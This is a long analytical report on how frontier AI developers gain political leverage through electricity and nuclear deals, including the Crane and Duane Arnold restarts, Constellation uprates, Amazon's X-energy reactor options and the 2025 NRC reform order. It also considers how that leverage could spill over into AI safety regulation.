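# Frontier AI developers as political actors in electricity and nuclear policy

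## How electricity is regulated and how a large buyer gains influence

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, along with Microsoft and Amazon, which build their own models and run other companies' models in their data centers. Training and running these models takes a great deal of electricity, and the developers are now among the largest new electricity customers in the United States. They sign long-term contracts to buy power from plants, including closed nuclear reactors that the contracts help reopen. They also back new reactor designs and argue before regulators about who should pay for the lines and plants that data centers need.

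Frontier AI developers are also the targets of AI safety regulation, which aims to prevent severe harm from the most capable models, for example by requiring developers to test them and report incidents. Some American states have passed such laws. The officials who write these rules may also want a data center in their state, or fear its effect on household bills. A company has political leverage when it can get a public decision that would otherwise have gone differently, because officials want something it controls or fear losing it. A spillover occurs when leverage gained in energy policy changes what happens to AI safety rules.

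### How much power, and who buys it

American data centers of every kind used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 4.7% of the national total. That equals a constant draw of 22 gigawatts, roughly the output of 22 large nuclear reactors. The Energy Department study behind the 2024 figure projects that data centers will use 521 to 843 terawatt-hours by 2030, or 9.5% to 15.3% of the national total. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) summarizes the study for Congress.

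Even the low end may be too high. Goldman Sachs expected in May 2026 that only 50% to 60% of the capacity due in the next one to two years would open on time, and grid operators in many regions cut their summer forecasts because data centers were arriving late. Demand is still rising fast. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, expected the 2026 summer peak to exceed 2025's by 11 gigawatts, largely because of data centers. The uncertainty is also political, because somebody has to pay for a power plant even if the customers it was built for never come.

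Frontier developers account for only part of this. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five developers with the most AI computing power together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) own data centers and sign power contracts themselves, while OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented computing power.

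OpenAI's rented data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts by then. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of this year. Comparable figures for data center owners are hard to find, but chip counts give an idea of scale. Google owned the equivalent of about five million Nvidia H100 processors at the end of 2025, compared with 1.7 million that OpenAI rented, though Google rents many of its own to other companies.

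AI developers often rent their computing, so the company that trains a model is often not the one that appears before the utility regulator. Anthropic's computing comes largely from Amazon and Google, and in 2026 it announced an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts. That year it also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis and part of Colossus 2. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans*, the company has also discussed securing at least 10 gigawatts of its own over several years. Developers that rent also take positions on electricity policy. Anthropic has said that it will cover the price increases its data centers cause for consumers, and that the American AI industry needs at least 50 gigawatts in the next several years.

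### Who decides what

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and low-voltage distribution lines deliver it to customers. In the early 1900s state legislatures gave each utility a monopoly over a territory. In return the utility had to serve everyone there and submit its prices to a state regulator. State utility commissions still approve retail prices and oversee local lines, and states decide where power plants go and what type they are. Governors appoint the commissioners in most states, and voters elect them in some.

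The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, which generators sell to the utilities that resell it to the public. A data center consumes the power it buys, so for decades regulators treated even the largest ones as retail customers and left them to the states, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In June 2026, FERC came close to the states' authority when it ordered six grid operators to justify their rules for connecting very large customers or propose better ones. Its chairwoman, Laura Swett, said the orders left plant siting and retail rates with the states, the Washington Examiner reported in *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

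A grid operator runs a region's transmission network and power market. PJM, the largest, covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, with more than 65 million people. Generators bid in its auctions, and the resulting prices affect retail bills. FERC approves the rules of every grid operator except the one in Texas, whose grid barely trades with its neighbors. The Southeast and much of the West have no regional operator. Utilities there commonly own the plants as well as the wires, so a state commission's vote on a new plant matters more.

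The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. The Energy Department lends money to energy projects, including nuclear plants, and can propose rules to FERC, as it did in October 2025 to start the proceeding on large customers. It can also issue emergency orders, such as one in May 2026 that authorized PJM, at its request, to call on data centers' backup generators as a last resort before a blackout.

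### From a request for power to the first bill

The developer of a hypothetical 500-megawatt data center in a PJM state needs a site, which requires local zoning approval, and state and local permits for backup generators and other energy equipment. Officials can stop a project at this stage. In July 2026 New York paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year while it writes rules for them.

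Next the developer asks the local utility for service, the route most developers prefer. The utility's engineers check whether the system could serve the data center during the few hours of the year when the grid has no power to spare, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and coldest winter nights. If the data center would overload the system then, it waits until someone builds more capacity. *Large Load Reform*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the wait at up to seven years in some regions. A customer that agrees to cut its demand in those hours may connect sooner, though Google has said that services such as Search and Maps limit how much it can cut. Utilities carry out these reviews, but public officials set the conditions. FERC's June 2026 orders concern this step, and in August the governor of Texas ordered a pause on data center development until the state had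 audited every project in its queue.

The state commission then decides the terms on which the utility may serve such a customer. It does so in a rate case, where the utility, its large customers and consumer advocates file testimony. The commission's decision goes into a tariff, the approved document that sets prices and conditions. By October 2025, Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri and Oregon had laws requiring separate tariffs for very large customers, according to a survey for the Connecticut General Assembly (2025). Such a tariff may include a minimum payment, which requires the customer to pay for a set share of its reserved capacity even if it uses less.

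The utility is seldom neutral. Investor-owned utilities earn a return on the capital they put into plants and lines, and a 500-megawatt customer gives them a reason to invest more. This incentive often puts the utility and the data center on the same side of the hearing. Commissions can refuse to let a utility recover money it spent badly, so *Gridlocked* (2026), a report from the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, overstates the case when it calls the return guaranteed.

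If the region needs a new plant, the state approves the site and the grid operator studies the plant's connection under rules that FERC sets. FERC has also approved faster processes that let selected plants skip the usual order. A reactor also needs NRC approval. The data center company can sign a power purchase agreement, a long contract for the plant's electricity that helps the owner raise finance. The plant then feeds the grid, and the data center draws power from the grid in a separate transaction. The company can instead build its own plant and connect it directly to the data center. About a quarter of planned data center capacity relies on that option, but only 2.2% of announced on-site power was running by mid-2026.

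A data center's first electricity bill reflects several public decisions. In PJM, the generation charge follows auction prices, and officials there have capped the price in the capacity auction, which pays plants to be available. FERC sets the transmission charge, which is passed on to customers largely unchanged. The state commission sets the distribution charge and any extras, such as help for low-income customers. Data centers generally pay for their electricity and their connection, but the cost of new plants and wider grid upgrades can spread to all customers (Harder, 2026, *Who pays for the AI power boom?*).

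Whether this raises household bills depends on how much serving the data center adds to the utility's costs. Suppose a utility spends $2 billion a year and sells 20 terawatt-hours, for an average price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The data center, running constantly, buys another 4.4 terawatt-hours a year. If it adds no costs, the average price falls to 8.2 cents. If serving it costs an extra $600 million a year, the average rises to about 10.7 cents. The average stays at 10 cents if the extra cost is about $440 million, and a good tariff makes the data center pay any cost above that.

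Both outcomes occur. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the states with the most data center growth generally saw prices fall between 2019 and 2025. In PJM, where spare capacity has run short, data centers appear to be one of several causes of the price increases in 2025 and 2026. Neuman and Nadworny (2026), in *How much are AI data centers adding to your electricity bill?*, found no easy way to work out the effect on a given household's bill. Officials therefore act on beliefs about data centers as much as on measurements, and the companies have good reason to try to shape those beliefs.

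### Structural and instrumental power

Political scientists distinguish between the structural and instrumental power that business has over government. Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) gives the classic account of structural power. Private firms decide whether and where to invest, and voters punish politicians when jobs disappear, so politicians protect business profits without being asked. Instrumental power is deliberate influence through lobbying, campaign donations, expertise and friends in office.

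Lindblom's critics pointed out that governments often defy business. Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, answered that business's structural power varies and is strongest where firms can most easily leave, so it is greater over an American state than over the federal government. Their evidence is the history of welfare laws. Before the Great Depression, state legislators who feared losing employers to neighboring states passed almost nothing that employers disliked. By 1929, six states had old-age pension laws, and about 1,000 people nationwide drew benefits. Once the Depression moved the question to Congress, employers could no longer play one state against another, and Social Security passed in 1935.

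Data centers fit the theory well, though not completely. A company choosing among five states can make all five governors worry about losing the project. Once it has built, it cannot threaten to move the data center, so its leverage should be greatest before it chooses a site. Scarce power weakens this leverage, because a state with spare capacity has something the company badly needs.

The threat also has to be believable. Fairfield (2016) argues in *Structural Power in Latin America* that the power exists only where officials think a measure will hurt investment, and that lobbying and expertise help persuade them, so the two kinds of power reinforce each other. An AI developer, for instance, knows far more about its own future demand than a commission does, and may have signed a nondisclosure agreement with the utility, a practice the AI Now Institute calls for rejecting in *Mobilize Authority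 Under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. Fairfield's main case, Chile, shows that protest can limit business power. Business there had an effective veto over tax reform until mass student protests broke it, but won back important concessions in 2014, when no comparable movement turned out for the bill itself.

Culpepper (2010) studied corporate takeover law in Europe and Japan and concluded that, in general, "business power goes down as political salience goes up," where salience means how much the public cares about an issue. Firms have the most influence on technical questions that voters ignore, where officials defer to experts and most of the experts work for firms.

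Utility regulation used to be a model of quiet politics, but it now attracts much more public attention. Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* describes how a routine hearing can turn into a "quiet referendum" on AI. Worland (2026) reports in *Understanding The Fraught Politics Of Powering AI* that Indiana's governor removed the head of the state's utility commission after it approved a rate increase. If Culpepper is right, developers should now be losing influence over electricity policy and should have better prospects in whatever parts of AI safety law the public does not follow.

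*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) makes two amendments that are relevant here. The first is that individual companies have displaced business associations as the main political actors, which lets governments play companies off against each other. The second is that companies and governments have structural power over each other. For example, Ireland depends on American technology firms, and those firms depend on Ireland's tax policy and its support in the European Union.

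### Six channels from electricity to AI safety rules

Energy influence could reach AI safety rules by at least six routes.

- Exchange: a company offers investment, or withholds it, in return for softer rules. A developer might tell a governor that its planned campus depends on a veto of a safety bill.
- Bundling: legislators put both subjects in one bill. A bill might shield households from data center costs in one part and override state AI laws in another.
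- Crowding out: electricity takes up the time that lawmakers have for AI. By September 2026 members of the current Congress had introduced at least a dozen bills on who pays for data centers' power.
- Shared machinery: the same lobbyists, contacts and funds serve both causes. A lobbyist who got to know a committee's staff over transmission lines can call them about incident reporting.
- Sunk commitments: long contracts make a slowdown costly, so a developer has more reason to fight rules that might delay a model. Anthropic has reportedly agreed to a $45 billion deal for 460 megawatts at a West Virginia campus with its own power plant, according to The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal*.
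- The reverse channel: governments use sites and power to impose conditions on developers. New York's permit pause works this way, though its stated aims are to protect ratepayers, the environment, the grid and communities, and model safety is not among them.

Exchange is the plainest case of leverage. *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, a study of the Obama years, describes firms that held back investment and promised to resume it in return for policy concessions. This threat fits AI safety less well, because moving a data center to another state does not free a developer from a law that applies to any company offering its models in the first state. The company would have to deliberately link its investment to safety policy, and somebody would probably notice. Crowding out can weaken safety rules without any company intending it or gaining leverage. In the reverse channel,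 the government has the leverage.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A company may get the outcome it wanted without having influenced it. Hacker and Pierson add that a company's public position is often a guess at the best deal available. A developer that supports a tariff with a minimum payment may like the tariff or may fear a worse one. So they look at which proposals passed, which failed, and whether the difference matches what business would accept. The equivalent here is to compare states that wanted data centers with states that did not.

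Docket filings, the documents that parties submit to a regulator, are the best record of what a company asked for and when. The federal proposal on large customers drew nearly 200 comments by the end of 2025, some of them from technology companies, according to JD Supra's *Federal–State Jurisdictional Issues Raised by Data Centers and Large Load Interconnections*. Comparing a request with the final order shows how much of it the regulator granted. The filings do not show why the commissioners agreed, and they leave out private settlement talks and anything the company marked confidential. They also cover only electricity, so a utility docket would not record a bargain over AI safety.

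Federal lobbying reports cover both electricity and AI policy, so they are the natural place to check whether a company uses the same lobbying operation for both. Each quarterly report lists the client, the lobbyists, the bills and the total spent. The reports do not include which side the client took or how much it spent on each issue, so a report that names both a transmission bill and an AI bill shows only that one team worked on both.

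A signed power purchase agreement is evidence of a developer's commitment. It has a set length and often a published size in megawatts, which is enough to judge how much the developer stands to lose from delay. However, prices and exit terms are usually secret, and announced figures tend to be ceilings. Anthropic's agreement with Amazon, for example, is for "up to 5 gigawatts", with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026.

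Press reports are often the only evidence of a private threat or promise, and so the only direct evidence of exchange. They depend on people who chose to talk and have their own interests. For example, the 1.4 gigawatt figure given above for Anthropic comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, its main competitor.

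## Microsoft, Google and the restart of closed nuclear plants

Power companies are trying to reopen three closed American nuclear plants: Crane in Pennsylvania, Duane Arnold in Iowa and Palisades in Michigan. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Crane, and Google from Duane Arnold. Palisades has no technology company among its buyers, so it gives some idea of how a restart goes without one. The three plants would supply 2.25 gigawatts in total, and the Energy Department is lending up to $4.4 billion for the work, according to *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (McDermott, 2026).

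All three closed before their licenses ran out, largely because their electricity cost too much. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it, or taking it permanently out of service.

### Crane and Microsoft's contract

The Crane Clean Energy Center is the new name for Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg. Unit 2 partly melted down in 1979, in the country's worst accident at a commercial nuclear plant, but Unit 1 ran until 2019, when Exelon, then the parent company of its current owner, Constellation, closed it. Exelon said that the reactor was losing money and that Pennsylvania's lawmakers had refused to subsidize it. In September 2024 Constellation announced that it would spend $1.6 billion to restart the 835-megawatt reactor and that Microsoft had signed a 20-year power purchase agreement, which provides income that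 the legislature had declined to supply.

In 2025, the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion for the restart, after the company had announced the project and signed Microsoft as the buyer. Constellation may have counted on federal help from the start, but the order of events suggests Microsoft's contract mattered more than the loan. Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Associated Press that taxpayers have no reason to help pay for restarts, because demand for the power is so strong that the projects carry little risk. Jennifer Gordon of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, called the lending a terrific way to get electricity the country needs.

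### Moving grid rights from one plant to another

A plant needs capacity interconnection rights to sell in PJM's capacity auction. These rights show that the grid can carry a set amount of the plant's power when demand is high. PJM agreed that Crane could reconnect in 2027 but found that the transmission upgrades needed to carry its full output might take until after 2030. Constellation (2026) explained in a filing to FERC that, until then, PJM could let Crane supply whatever amount PJM's annual studies showed the grid could handle.

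Constellation had spare rights at Eddystone, a gas- and oil-fired plant near Philadelphia. It had planned to retire two 380-megawatt units there in May 2025, but the Energy Department kept them running with a series of emergency orders. On March 31, 2026, Constellation asked FERC to waive PJM's rules so it could move the two units' 760 megawatts of rights to Crane. It argued that Eddystone could still run under the orders as an "energy resource", a plant that sells electricity but cannot take part in the capacity market. RTO Insider, a trade publication, reported that Constellation also pointed to the department's instruction that the units did not count as capacity.

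PJM took no firm side, telling FERC that it still had to study the transfer and that a waiver should not prejudge the result. PJM's independent market monitor, an outside body that watches the market for abuses, opposed the waiver. It argued that FERC refuses waivers that upset settled expectations or harm other companies in the market, Utility Dive reported.

FERC approved Constellation's waiver request on June 1. It found that the company had acted in good faith and that the waiver was narrow, solved a concrete problem and would not harm third parties, according to the American Nuclear Society's *FERC approves Constellation waiver request on Crane restart*. FERC also thought the transfer might let Crane operate in full before the end of 2030.

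The decision helped Constellation, but the restart did not depend on it. Executives had said they could start the reactor in 2027 even if FERC refused, though perhaps without delivering all of its power. The waiver therefore mostly affects how much capacity Constellation can sell from Crane and how soon. Microsoft may also gain, depending on who gets the capacity payments under its contract, but the companies have not published the terms.

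The transfer may have come at the expense of other power plants. The Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups, which were already challenging the emergency orders at Eddystone, argued that it shows how old units that stay open take up room on the grid that new plants could use.

### The NRC's review and the objections to it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a draft environmental assessment of the restart on June 8, 2026, and accepted comments until July 8. On June 9 the agency announced in *NRC Finds No Significant Environmental Impact from Proposed Crane Clean Energy Center* (2026) that it had "determined" that the restart would have no significant environmental impact, though the same release described the assessment as a draft. Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, circulated the draft to its readers, who might reasonably have doubted that their comments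 would affect the outcome. In September the NRC and the Energy Department's loan office issued the final assessment, which reached the same conclusion.

Because of that finding, the project does not need a full environmental impact statement. The Energy Department published one for its 2025 loan, but it reused a statement the NRC had filed in 2009, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE/EIS-0574* (2025).

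Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objects to the restarts on safety grounds. He points out that most American plants were designed to withstand the natural disasters of the 1970s and 1980s, and that climate change has since made extreme weather more frequent and severe. Duane Arnold closed two months early in 2020 after a windstorm damaged it. Lyman thinks that owners could make the closed plants safe if they spent enough and regulators set the right standard, but that neither is happening.

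The NRC's environmental finding mainly covers the plant's effects on its surroundings, so it does not really address Lyman's concern about the weather's effects on the plant. That concern falls under the licensing requests. Constellation needs an exemption from the rules and three license amendments, and its requests were still before the NRC in late September. The NRC is considering them while it carries out executive orders to streamline its work.

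If the NRC agrees, Crane can run until April 19, 2034, when its old license was due to expire. Constellation plans to ask for an extension to 2054. It told World Nuclear News in September that the restart was ahead of schedule. Constellation also has to finish the repairs and load the fuel before the reactor can start in 2027. PJM's studies will determine how much of its power the plant can deliver at first.

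### Duane Arnold, Palisades and what an AI buyer adds

Closing Duane Arnold, Iowa's only nuclear plant, was supposed to save customers $300 million because wind and other sources were cheaper. Its owner, NextEra Energy, plans to restart it by early 2029 under an agreement it signed with Google in October 2025. Google puts the plant's output at more than 600 megawatts. NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, calls the project "a perfect example of data centers paying their own way," because none of the cost falls on Iowa's households.

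That is true of electricity bills if Ketchum is right about the contract, but taxpayers carry some of the risk. The Energy Department's loans for Crane and Palisades total about $2.5 billion, which leaves up to $1.9 billion for Duane Arnold.

| Plant | Closed | Buyer | Federal loan | Planned restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 2019 | Microsoft | $1 billion | 2027 |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 2020 | Google | up to about $1.9 billion | by early 2029 |
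| Palisades, Michigan | 2022 | No technology company | up to $1.5 billion | by March 2027 |

Palisades is the furthest along. Holtec, a nuclear services company, bought the plant after it closed and began dismantling it, but did nothing irreversible. Michigan officials wanted to keep the jobs and the power, so they encouraged Holtec to reopen the plant and gave it state money. The Biden administration approved the federal loan in 2024, and the Trump administration continued to pay it out. Holtec began loading fuel in August 2026 but stopped when a fuel assembly tilted out of position. The plant's power purchase agreements require it to be in service by March 2027.

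A restart does not require an AI company. The federal government lent to all three plants, whether or not an AI company was involved. In Michigan, the state government did much of what Microsoft did in Pennsylvania, where the legislature had turned down the reactor's owner.

A technology company's purchases will also replace a state subsidy at the Clinton plant in Illinois, which never closed. Meta will start buying the plant's output in June 2027, after the subsidy program expires, according to World Nuclear News' *Meta, Constellation sign 20-year clean power deal*. Constellation says the contract will preserve 1,100 jobs and $13.5 million a year in tax revenue.

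An AI company that buys a plant's power mainly provides long-term income at a premium price, which the state would otherwise have to provide if it wanted the plant open. This spares legislators an awkward vote and may earn the company some goodwill with them, although three plants are too few to show how much that goodwill matters. Spencer's objection to federal loans is stronger for Crane and Duane Arnold than for Palisades, which has no technology company to guarantee its income.

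### Google's deal with Constellation and the federal loan

Owners can also get more power out of running reactors through uprates, which replace or improve equipment such as turbines and steam generators. On October 6, 2026, Google and Constellation announced a 20-year power purchase agreement that would add 890 megawatts at 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Constellation expects to invest $4.3 billion because Google has promised to buy the power, though press accounts sometimes attribute that figure to Google. Constellation expects to finish the first uprate by 2028, and Google expects the rest before the end of 2032.

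*Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants* (Corio, 2026), written on Google's behalf, describes the company as the "anchor customer" whose payments let Constellation invest at no cost to other customers. Most of the electricity in the deal is not new, however, because Google also signed a 15-year contract for 2,700 megawatts from Constellation's existing plants in PJM, three times as much as the uprates will add. Constellation says this income will keep the plants economically viable. Constellation has also agreed to use Google's Gemini AI to plan and run the work.

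Three weeks later the Energy Department announced a conditional loan of up to $5 billion to Constellation for uprates that would add nearly 1.1 gigawatts at eight plants in Illinois, Maryland and Pennsylvania (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power*, 2026).

The loan and Google's contract appear to cover mostly the same projects. Amazon had signed a contract with Constellation on September 30 for 190 megawatts at the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, which is also on the department's list. Together the Google and Amazon contracts support about 1,080 megawatts, which matches the loan's "nearly 1.1 gigawatts". Constellation said the loan builds on its private contracts, according to World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026).

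Google's contract includes a plant in New Jersey, and the department's list has none there, so the loan can cover at most five of Google's six plants. The list also includes Clinton, where Meta's contract supports a 30-megawatt uprate. The department did not say how much capacity each plant would add, so the exact overlap is unclear. But adding Google's 890 megawatts to the department's 1.1 gigawatts would count most of the new capacity twice.

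The loan is also far from certain. Constellation must first meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions, and it says the commitment is not by itself a final decision to proceed with any particular uprate. If the loan closes, it could cover most of the more than $7 billion that Constellation plans to invest under the Google and Amazon contracts. As at Crane, the government offered the loan after the AI companies had signed their contracts.

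### What Microsoft would owe if AI work slowed

Crane offers a way to estimate how strongly a sunk commitment might push a developer to resist safety rules. The contract price is secret, so this estimate assumes that Microsoft pays $110 per megawatt-hour. It also assumes that the reactor runs at 90% of its maximum output over the year, which is typical for American reactors.

835 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year

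At $110 per megawatt-hour, Crane's power would cost Microsoft about $720 million a year, or $14.5 billion over 20 years. Each $10 change in the price would change the annual bill by $66 million. Constellation does not have a license to run Crane for the full 20 years. The approvals now before the NRC would let the plant run only until 2034, by which time Microsoft would have paid $5 billion or a little less.

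Microsoft might still owe this money if it needed less power for AI, depending on the contract. Under a typical power purchase agreement, the buyer pays for whatever the plant generates, even if it doesn't need the power, and pays nothing when the plant is not running. If Crane's contract works this way, a slowdown in AI would not reduce the bill. Microsoft could still use the power for its other cloud services or resell it. If it resold all of it at $60 per megawatt-hour, for example, it would lose $50 per megawatt-hour, or about $330 million a year.

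Some companies outside the AI industry do want nuclear power. In June 2026 Walmart agreed to buy 176 megawatts from Constellation's Dresden plant in Illinois, in two 15-year terms (Constellation, 2026). But that is only about a fifth of Crane's output, and Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, described it as the first such contract with a large retailer. Microsoft would probably also find resale hardest when it most needed it, because data centers account for much of the growth in demand in PJM, and an industry-wide slowdown would tend to lower the price of the power it was trying to sell.

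Even so, a safety rule that left a data center idle would cost a developer far more in unused chips than in unwanted power. Anthropic's reported deal for 460 megawatts in West Virginia is worth $45 billion. At $110 per megawatt-hour, 20 years of electricity for a site that size would cost about $8 billion, so most of the money must be for other things, presumably chips and buildings. A rule that delayed one new model need not leave anything idle, because the company could use the same chips to run its existing models.

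### Indirect influence

Constellation is the applicant in every proceeding on Crane. It asked FERC for the waiver and the NRC for the exemption and license amendments, and it borrowed the $1 billion. Microsoft supplies the revenue that makes the requests worth filing. None of FERC's four grounds for the waiver concerns who buys the power, so a plant owner selling to an ordinary utility could have made the same request. But Constellation relied in its request on PJM's urgent need for new capacity, and much of that need comes from data centers.

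Plant owners do not always name their buyers, even to investors. In August 2026 Constellation reported new contracts of 15 to 20 years but named only Walmart among the customers, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. Buyers are easier to identify when a state commission has to approve the arrangement. For example, the cloud company Oracle has offered to take part of the output of Wisconsin's Point Beach plant and absorb about $300 million of its rising costs, a plan the state's commission must approve.

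Federal policy offers more evidence of influence. In March 2026 the Energy Department launched a program called UPRISE to gain 5 gigawatts from existing and closed reactors. One of its stated aims is to help plant owners and large electricity users reach agreements. Google expects its own contracts to deliver nearly a quarter of the 5 gigawatts by the end of the decade, so the administration needs Google, or buyers like it, to meet its target. This is close to what Lindblom meant by structural power, since the government is offering help that suits the companies and there is no sign that they threatened to withhold investment. The evidence of leverage is weaker, because the administration already wanted more nuclear power and set the goal in an executive order in May 2025, before Google signed its Duane Arnold contract.

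Nothing in the public record of these deals connects them to AI safety rules. This rules out bundling, but not a private exchange. Of the six channels, only sunk commitments is visible here, and its effect looks small for Microsoft.

If the Constellation loan closes in full, the Energy Department will have lent up to $7.9 billion to projects that rely largely on Microsoft, Google and Amazon for their income. A sharp fall in those companies' demand for power would make the loans riskier, which gives the federal government a financial incentive to want AI to keep growing. The incentive is modest, since the department's loan office had more than $289 billion in lending authority when it launched UPRISE.

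## Small reactor deals and the rewriting of nuclear licensing rules

Existing plants can supply only a limited amount of extra power, so AI companies have also backed new reactor designs. Many are small modular reactors, which typically produce 300 megawatts or less each. Their designers hope to build them in large numbers from standard parts. Amazon supports the Xe-100, from the Maryland company X-energy. Each reactor would produce 80 megawatts of electricity, about a tenth of Crane's output, and X-energy plans to sell them in groups of four or twelve.

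Helium, rather than water, cools the Xe-100's core. The fuel consists of more than 200,000 graphite pebbles, each containing about 18,000 uranium particles with coatings that trap the radioactive products of fission. X-energy claims in its 2026 investor prospectus that the reactor would cool itself after a total loss of power, without operator action or added water. The company therefore expects a safety zone with a radius of 400 meters, compared with 16 kilometers around a conventional plant. A reactor with a zone that small could be built next to a data center, but only if regulators accept the safety case.

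### Why the first buyer matters

A small reactor produces too little electricity to spread the cost of engineers, guards and licensing as widely as a large one does, so its designer has to save money by building the same design many times. The first few units get few of those savings. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, both large, cost more than $16 billion each and finished seven years late, partly because they were the first of their type in the country. The second reportedly cost about 20% less than the first. X-energy cites estimates that repeated building could eventually save more than 30%.

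Every utility has a reason to let another company build the first plant. If power from that plant costs $100 per megawatt-hour and power from a later one costs $70, the first customer pays 43% more than a customer who waits. A state commission may well refuse to let a utility add that premium to household bills. A company that wants many plants and can afford the early ones has more reason to pay it. Amazon and X-energy aim to bring more than 5 gigawatts of Xe-100 reactors online in the United States by 2039, which would take over 60 reactors.

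Other AI companies have made similar deals. Google has backed the reactor designer Kairos Power, which is to supply the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. In January 2026 Meta signed agreements with two more designers, TerraPower and Oklo. Amazon's partner went public in 2026, so it must tell investors how firm its orders are.

### What Amazon has agreed to buy

The small reactor deals are not very firm. X-energy's filings describe options, although The Next Web's *Amazon-backed nuclear startup X-energy files for an IPO* described Amazon as "committing to purchase" as much as 5 gigawatts. X-energy's prospectus counts 144 reactors, or more than 11 gigawatts, from Amazon, the chemical company Dow and the British energy company Centrica, but only "assuming each customer exercises its contingent rights in full". The company was working to deliver eight reactors, totaling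 640 megawatts, at its first two sites.

One of those sites is Cascade, near Richland, Washington, where the public power agency Energy Northwest already runs a nuclear plant. In October 2024, Amazon agreed to pay for early development work there and led a $500 million investment in X-energy, according to S&P Global's *Amazon signs deals to help spur new small nuclear reactors* (2024). In return, Amazon got the right to buy the output of the first four reactors. Energy Northwest has the option to build the other eight and would offer their power to both Amazon and local utilities.

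When the two sides announced the project, they still had to finalize a power purchase agreement, Energy Intelligence's *Newbuild* noted. Two years later they had published no price, contract length or delivery date. They had not announced a decision to build, and the NRC had received no permit application, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026).

Amazon's second project is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 X-energy and the utility AEP agreed to study a 12-reactor plant near a retired coal plant in Sullivan County, Indiana, and Amazon will fund development as the work reaches milestones. Walton (2026), in *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy*, reported that if the project goes ahead, Amazon would buy the power under a long-term contract that covers the cost of building and running the plant. Amazon has not yet made that commitment, which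 would be far larger than the one at Cascade.

The table compares Amazon's projects with two small reactor plants that have construction permits and no AI company as the main buyer.

| Project | Size | Who is behind it | Purchase terms | Licensing, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, Washington | 320 MW, possibly 960 MW | Energy Northwest, with Amazon's money since October 2024 | Amazon may buy the first 320 MW | No application as of November 30 |
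| Sullivan County, Indiana | 960 MW | AEP, with Amazon's money since October 2026 | Amazon would buy the power if AEP builds the plant | Feasibility study |
| Further Xe-100s by 2039 | Rest of the 5 GW target | Amazon and X-energy | Options | No projects announced |
| Seadrift, Texas | 320 MW | Dow | Power and steam for Dow's own site | Construction permit, November 2026 |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | 300 MW | TVA | TVA will own the plant and supply its region | Construction permit, September 2026 |

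Fuel may also slow Amazon's plans. The Xe-100 needs uranium enriched to as much as 15.5%, compared with under 5% in conventional reactors, and few plants in the world can make it. X-energy's first fuel factory will be able to supply 11 reactors. The Texas plant and the first phase of Cascade would use enough fuel for eight, leaving too little for the Indiana plant, which would need fuel from another factory.

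X-energy depends heavily on Amazon, which risks little by keeping these options open. X-energy told investors in November that both projects were preliminary and needed Amazon's funding, so a change in Amazon's priorities could disrupt both.

Indiana had prepared for such a project. Governor Mike Braun and the legislature had adopted tax credits and other support for nuclear power since 2025, and X-energy (2026) credited these policies. Lindblom would expect states to court investors this way without waiting for a threat. The deal also suits Braun politically because Amazon promises to pay its full costs without passing them to others, and the head of the state's utility commission lost the job over a rate increase.

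### The 2025 order on the NRC

On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its rules (*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Federal Register, 2025). He blamed the agency for stalling nuclear power, saying that only two of the reactors it had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. He set a goal of expanding American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, and named artificial intelligence among the industries that would use the power.

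The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and a year to decide on any application to keep an existing one running. The second deadline matters to Constellation, which wants to extend Crane's license to 2054. The deadlines pause only if the applicant is at fault. The NRC bills applicants by the hour. To enforce the deadlines, the order caps those fees, so the agency would have to absorb the cost of a review that ran long.

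Trump also told the NRC to reconsider how it limits radiation. The agency assumes that any dose carries some risk and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose (the linear no-threshold model). It therefore requires plants to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already below the legal limit. In the order, Trump called the model unscientific and asked the NRC to consider fixed limits instead.

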